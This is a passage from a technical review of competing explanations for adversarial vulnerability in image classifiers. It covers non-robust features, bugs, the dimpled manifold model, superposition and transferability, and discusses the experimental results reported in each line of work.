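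An experiment could distinguish these explanations by changing the dimension directly. One could train a network without adversarial examples but penalise confident answers on the samples reached from noise, then test it with AutoAttack. If a smaller accepted set causes robustness, robust accuracy should rise. One could also fine-tune a robust network to label noise confidently and see whether it becomes easier to attack near photographs. Measuring networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit would also help, since they can be robust without adversarial training.

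Feather and colleagues provide partial evidence that the two properties can vary separately. Some changes to training or architecture made the matched images more recognisable to people, but their recognisability did not consistently track the network's vulnerability to adversarial attacks. They did not measure the dimension of the accepted sets, so the causal question remains open.

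## Explanations based on learned features

The geometric accounts treat most adversarial perturbations as meaningless changes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues for the main rival account, in which an attack reverses a pattern that predicts the class of natural images but is too faint for people to notice. If so, a network can learn its task well and still fail under attack, because it relies on evidence that people do not use.

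### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ from images to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes with labels $y=\pm1$, a feature is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,]\ge\rho \quad\text{for some } \rho>0,$$

and robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst permitted perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} y f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma>0 .$$

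A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second, even for $\gamma=0$. The tiny second coordinate in the proof by Bastounis and colleagues is an extreme example. Ordinary training favors features only by how well they predict the label, so it gives robust features no advantage over non-robust ones.

To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues ran a relabelling experiment:

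1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, they chose a target class and added a small perturbation, with an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.5, that made the network predict that class.
3. They replaced the image's label with the target class. A dog perturbed towards "cat" still looked like a dog but now had the label "cat", so the training set looked mislabelled to a person.
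4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

The targets were chosen at random in one version, and in the other every image of a class received the same wrong target. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on clean test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
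| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-target result is harder to reconcile with meaningless perturbations, as a two-class example shows. Suppose natural images lie at $s=1$ or $s=-1$ along the data surface, and an attack moves them by 0.1 in a normal direction that carries no information. An image at $s=1$ then receives the label −1 and a normal coordinate of −0.1. The new network can fit the wrong labels using the normal coordinate, the reversed sign of $s$, or both. Clean test images have a normal coordinate of zero, so the network could classify them only by the reversed sign of $s$ and would get them all wrong. The 43.7% accuracy suggests that the perturbations contain patterns that also occur in clean images of the target class.

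The random-target result is weaker evidence. Random labels are initially unrelated to an image's visible content, so a perturbation that makes a dog look even very slightly more like a cat can create a relation. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leakage with a linear classifier restricted to ten provably robust features. Trained on the random-target images, it had 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, which matches the Restricted ImageNet figure, but the leakage is a larger share of the CIFAR-10 figure of 63.3%. With fixed targets, the same classifier had only 6.81% accuracy, which is below chance, so leakage does not explain the fixed-target result.

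Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the experiment on five medical data sets. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, the relabelled data gave 59.24% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. They used random targets, so Goh's objection applies here too, but it does not apply to their comparison of standard and adversarial training. Adversarial training, which discourages fragile features, lowered accuracy on clean PathMNIST images from 88.55% to 76.08% but raised accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted ones from 24.89% to 45.78%. Prach and Lampert's CIFAR-10 experiment also supports the premise without relabelling, since their network reached about 85% accuracy using only faint, low-variance directions.

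### The dimpled manifold reading

Shamir and colleagues explain the fixed-target result with their dimpled manifold model, in which the decision boundary passes just below the cats on the data surface and just above everything else. Turning a cat into a "deer" pushes it down through the boundary, to about twice the depth of the dimple, and turning a bird into a "cat" pushes it up by the same amount. The new network's boundary has to pass above the displaced cats and below the displaced birds. If its dimples are as shallow as the first network's, the two boundaries nearly coincide, and clean images fall on the correct sides.

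This explanation does not assume that the perturbation resembles anything in a natural image, but it does depend on the depth of the new dimples. If the new boundary were more than twice the original dimple depth from the displaced images, clean images would fall on the wrong side, as in the two-class example. Shamir and colleagues say that their reading does not necessarily contradict the feature account. In both, the relabelled images carry information that the first network learned about the classes.

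### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that fool one network without containing anything a new network can use. Each step of his attack lowers the loss

$$L(f,x,y_{\text{target}})+\mathbb{E}_i\,[\,L(f_i,x,y)\,],$$

where $f$ is the network under attack and the $f_i$ are ten others of the same design with different random starts. The first term pushes $f$ towards the wrong label, and the second keeps the other networks at the correct one. He then repeated the fixed-target experiment on CIFAR-10, shifting each label to the next class. The table shows results for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

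| Perturbations | Fool the attacked network | Fool a newly trained network | Network trained on them, correct labels | Network trained on them, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The second row is close to what the two-class example predicts for meaningless perturbations. The network learned the visible content with the wrong labels instead of learning from the perturbations, and it failed on correctly labelled images. This result is hard to reconcile with the simplest dimpled picture, which has only one vertical direction, so that any perturbation that crosses the boundary should reveal where the boundary lies. Some normal directions must therefore matter to many networks and others to only one.

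In the first row, the visible content again had more influence than the fragile patterns, though less than in the second row. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, reply that networks trained on their own fixed-target data preferred the fragile patterns. Nakkiran's ℓ2 test supports this, with 33.2% accuracy on correct labels and 27.3% on shifted ones, so the preference seems to depend on the attack. Engstrom and colleagues also accept that adversarial examples can be bugs, but they claim that useful fragile features are also a cause, so removing every bug would leave some vulnerability.

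Nakkiran also shows how a bug can arise when the data contain no fragile pattern. Each of his images is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. A ResNet-18 trained to 99.9% accuracy on 10,000 of these images changes its prediction on almost every test image after changes of 0.01. The network is still robust after one pass through the data, so the fragility comes from fitting the wrong labels, which is consistent with the law of robustness.

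His more basic objection is that the definition counts any steep response to a direction normal to the data as a useful non-robust feature. For example, if all data lie on the line $z=0$, the functions $x$ and $x+100z$ agree on every natural input, but only the first is robust. The fixed-target experiment is stricter than the definition, because the new network must find a pattern that also helps on clean images. Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments support a stronger statement than their definitions express.

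### Separating features from bugs

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) score individual adversarial examples. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts, measure how much a perturbation changes the copies' average prediction, and divide this by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the copies respond to the perturbation as they would to a real change of class, and a score near 0 means that the perturbation exploits a bug specific to the attacked network.

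For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 39.6% of successful attacks at a budget of 3/255 scored below 0.10, but only 0.2% did at 8/255. Bugs thus often need smaller perturbations than features do. Bugs still exist at 8/255, where Nakkiran's attack finds them for nearly every image, but standard attacks, which use the full budget to minimize the loss for the target class, seldom produce them.

The two kinds also respond differently to small changes in the image. Crawford and colleagues cropped, flipped, rotated and recoloured adversarial images at random, as they had done with the training images. Images from ordinary attacks kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while those from Nakkiran's attack kept it only 3.9% of the time and usually reverted to the correct label.

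Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that seeks weights for which small changes keep the loss low, reduced the share of low scores at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%. The average ℓ2 perturbation needed to change the copies' outputs stayed at 0.38, whereas adversarial training raised it to 1.61. A smoother loss therefore seems to remove bugs without making the shared features more robust. However, the score identifies features by agreement between networks, and networks trained on the same data could also share a weakness that corresponds to no useful pattern.

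Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how useful non-robust features are. They built CIFAR-10 images containing either mainly robust features, taken from an adversarially trained classifier, or mainly non-robust features, taken from an ordinary one. They then trained networks on these images by four methods, three of which use no labels, and measured the accuracy of a linear classifier on each learned representation. In the worst case, robust features preserved 79.1% of the accuracy that the same method achieved with original images, and non-robust features preserved 30.7%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for supervised learning.

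However, a method without labels has little reason to pick out a faint pattern from much stronger visible content, even if the pattern predicts the class. The result is therefore compatible with the narrower claim that a supervised network uses such patterns because they help it predict the class. A second finding weakens the explanation more. Ilyas and colleagues had reported that ordinary training on robust-feature images produces a fairly robust network, which suggested that vulnerability lies largely in the data. Li and colleagues found that networks trained this way have little robustness under AutoAttack. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, such a network kept 42.2% accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. Most of the successful attacks on the ordinarily trained network at 8/255 used shared features, so ordinary training had found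 fragile patterns even in data built to exclude them.

### Superposition

Another account locates the problem in how a network stores its features. Suppose that each feature corresponds to a direction $v_i$ of length 1 in a layer's activations. A layer with $m$ neurons has room for only $m$ perpendicular directions. If most features are absent from most images, the network can store more than $m$ of them in directions that overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. When the features have strengths $a_i$, reading off feature $j$ gives

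$$v_j\cdot\sum_i a_i v_i = a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

The last sum is interference. It stays small on natural images, which contain few features at once, but an attacker can activate many features slightly so that their interference adds up.

How much overlap between features helps an attacker depends on the norm. If 100 features are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, the squared overlaps of any one feature with all 100, including itself, sum to 5. A change of fixed ℓ2 length in the feature strengths can then shift the reading of one feature $\sqrt5\approx2.2$ times as far as it could without overlap. If each strength is limited separately, as in the ℓ∞ norm, the factor can reach about 21. Overlap in a single layer therefore adds only modestly to ℓ2 vulnerability, though the effect may build up over several layers.

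Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether changing superposition affects robustness and vice versa. Their toy models compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. They trained 30 models on data in which each feature was present in between 10% and 100% of inputs. Rarer features led to more superposition and larger reconstruction errors under attack, apart from a dip where features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and the average interference in an ordinary model was about twice that in a robust one.

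Gorton and Lewis could intervene only on robustness in real networks. They took ImageNet ResNet-18 networks trained against attacks of different strengths and fitted sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time. The activations of more robust networks were easier to rebuild, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They know of no other explanation, but robust networks may instead discard fine detail, so that their activations vary in fewer directions. Strong attacks also raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. Interference would produce this increase, but inputs unlike the training data might activate many features for other reasons.

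Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a toy task in which the true class after a perturbation is always known. The input lists evidence for $k$ classes, and the network must name the class with the most evidence after squeezing the input through $m$ dimensions. For an encoding matrix $W_e$ and class vectors $w_j$, the best ℓ2 attack from class $j$ to class $t$ follows

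$$\delta\propto W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_j).$$

Attacks found by projected gradient descent had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this direction. When $m=k$, the network stored the classes at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. Superposition is therefore sufficient for vulnerability in this task.

The evidence from their image classifiers is less direct. They inserted a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers and compared an attack's effects on the other classes with those predicted from the class vectors. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between actual and predicted effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. But with two dimensions, two numbers determine the changes in all ten class scores, so any attack that raises one score and lowers another must have largely predictable effects on the rest. The correlation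 also describes only the form an attack takes and doesn't measure how small the attack can be.

Superposition is also not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, as Stevinson and colleagues accept. A linear classifier of 3s and 7s is vulnerable even though it has no hidden features to pack together. Networks that separate only two CIFAR-10 classes don't have to crowd their class vectors, but Sutton and colleagues still fooled them on 90% of images. Superposition could contribute in these networks only through earlier layers.

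### Feature compression

Gao and colleagues argue that networks are fragile because they use only a small part of the information that separates the classes. In their example of $d$ random points with $d$ labels, the best classifier picks the nearest point, and the fitted network is only about $1/\sqrt d$ as robust, up to a constant factor. For 3,072 inputs, $1/\sqrt d$ is 1.8%.

Unlike the other classifier, the network uses only the part of each point that is perpendicular to all the other points. Both classifiers tolerate random noise about $\sqrt d$ times as large as the worst-case perturbation, so this ratio does not distinguish them.

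The perpendicular part is a useful non-robust feature under Ilyas and colleagues' definition, but it also belongs to the larger pattern that the robust classifier uses. Unlike Ilyas and colleagues, Gao and colleagues therefore argue that removing it from the data would be a mistake. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) similarly proposes that fragile features respond to small patterns entangled with larger, robust ones. The $1/\sqrt d$ ratio may not carry over to photographs.

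### Transfer and human perception as tests

The transfer of adversarial examples between models is the strongest evidence that their cause is something networks share. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* notes that transfer is hard to reconcile with the idea that each training run leaves its own random quirks. Useful features offer a direct explanation, because separately trained networks will find the same predictive patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures and found that those that learned more from the fixed-target images were also more susceptible to attacks made for the original network. Nakkiran's perturbations fit the same trend, since they don't transfer and networks don't learn useful features from them.

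However, attacks can transfer between networks even when what the networks share is not a useful pattern. In Stevinson and colleagues' toy task, only 5% of attacks transferred when the inputs were independent, because each network arranged its features differently. When correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network, 98% transferred. Vardi and colleagues' theorem also gives a perturbation that works on many networks trained on the same points, even if the labels are random. The theorem cannot explain the transfer that Szegedy and colleagues observed between networks trained on different images, but useful features and shared interference both can.

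Shamir and colleagues suggest that people resist attacks because their visual system has learned the data surface and in effect projects each image back onto it. If so, a perturbation perpendicular to that surface should not affect people's judgements. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed the labels that machines would give to adversarial images, and did better than chance on most of them. This shows that people can detect relevant patterns when asked to look for them, but not that the images fool them.

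The time-limited experiments of 2018 come closer to testing misperception. People who saw the images only briefly made more mistakes on adversarial images than on images with the same perturbation turned upside down, so general loss of image quality does not explain the effect. At least some perturbations are therefore meaningful to human vision too. But strong perturbations built to fool several models are more likely to use shared features than bugs, so the result is weak evidence about a typical attack on one network at 8/255.

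### Where the explanations meet and differ

A feature and a direction in input space can be the same thing. Suppose two equally common classes differ in a coordinate $s$ along the data surface, with averages of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and in a faint coordinate $z$, with averages of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. If both coordinates are normally distributed and independent, the most accurate classifier weights each by its average divided by its variance, so it predicts the class from the sign of $s+40z$. It is right 98.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for $s$ alone. But an image at its class average is only 0.125 from the boundary, compared with 1 when using $s$ alone.

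The same classifier can be described in three ways. Ilyas and colleagues would call $z$ a useful non-robust feature. Tanay and Griffin would say that the boundary tilts towards a low-variance direction until it lies within 1.4° of the data surface. In terms of stability, the score is forty times as sensitive to $z$ as to $s$.

Ilyas and colleagues analyse the general version of this model and attribute its vulnerability to a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. The classifier measures distance in each direction relative to how much the data vary in it, while an ℓ2 attacker treats all directions alike. They prove that adversarial training blends the two measures, with much the same effect as increasing the variance in every direction. In the example, adding 0.25 to both variances before computing the weights increases the average image's distance from the boundary to 0.94 but lowers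 accuracy to 85.3%.

The explanations part ways if $z$ has the same average in both classes. It then says nothing about the label, and any weight on it must come from the random start, overfitting or interference. They therefore disagree about how much of a network's response to faint directions helps it predict the label, which leads to different predictions:

- If the response is useless, removing the faint directions should cost no clean accuracy. If it is useful, accuracy should fall, as it does in the example from 98.7% to 84.1%.
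- More training data with correct labels should reduce bugs caused by overfitting. Useful fragile patterns would remain, because a larger sample contains them too.
- Weight decay should improve robustness if the cause is leftover normal weights. Stevinson and colleagues found that stronger weight decay squeezed a transformer's representation from 29 effective dimensions to 6 and made attacks follow the interference pattern more closely. They suggest that it can increase vulnerability. Testing the same networks with AutoAttack would help decide between these predictions.
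- If superposition is the main cause, widening a network while keeping the task fixed should make it more robust. The results so far disagree. Von Berg and colleagues found that the average margin grew with width before levelling off, while Vardi and colleagues found about the same vulnerability from 100 to 8,000 neurons.
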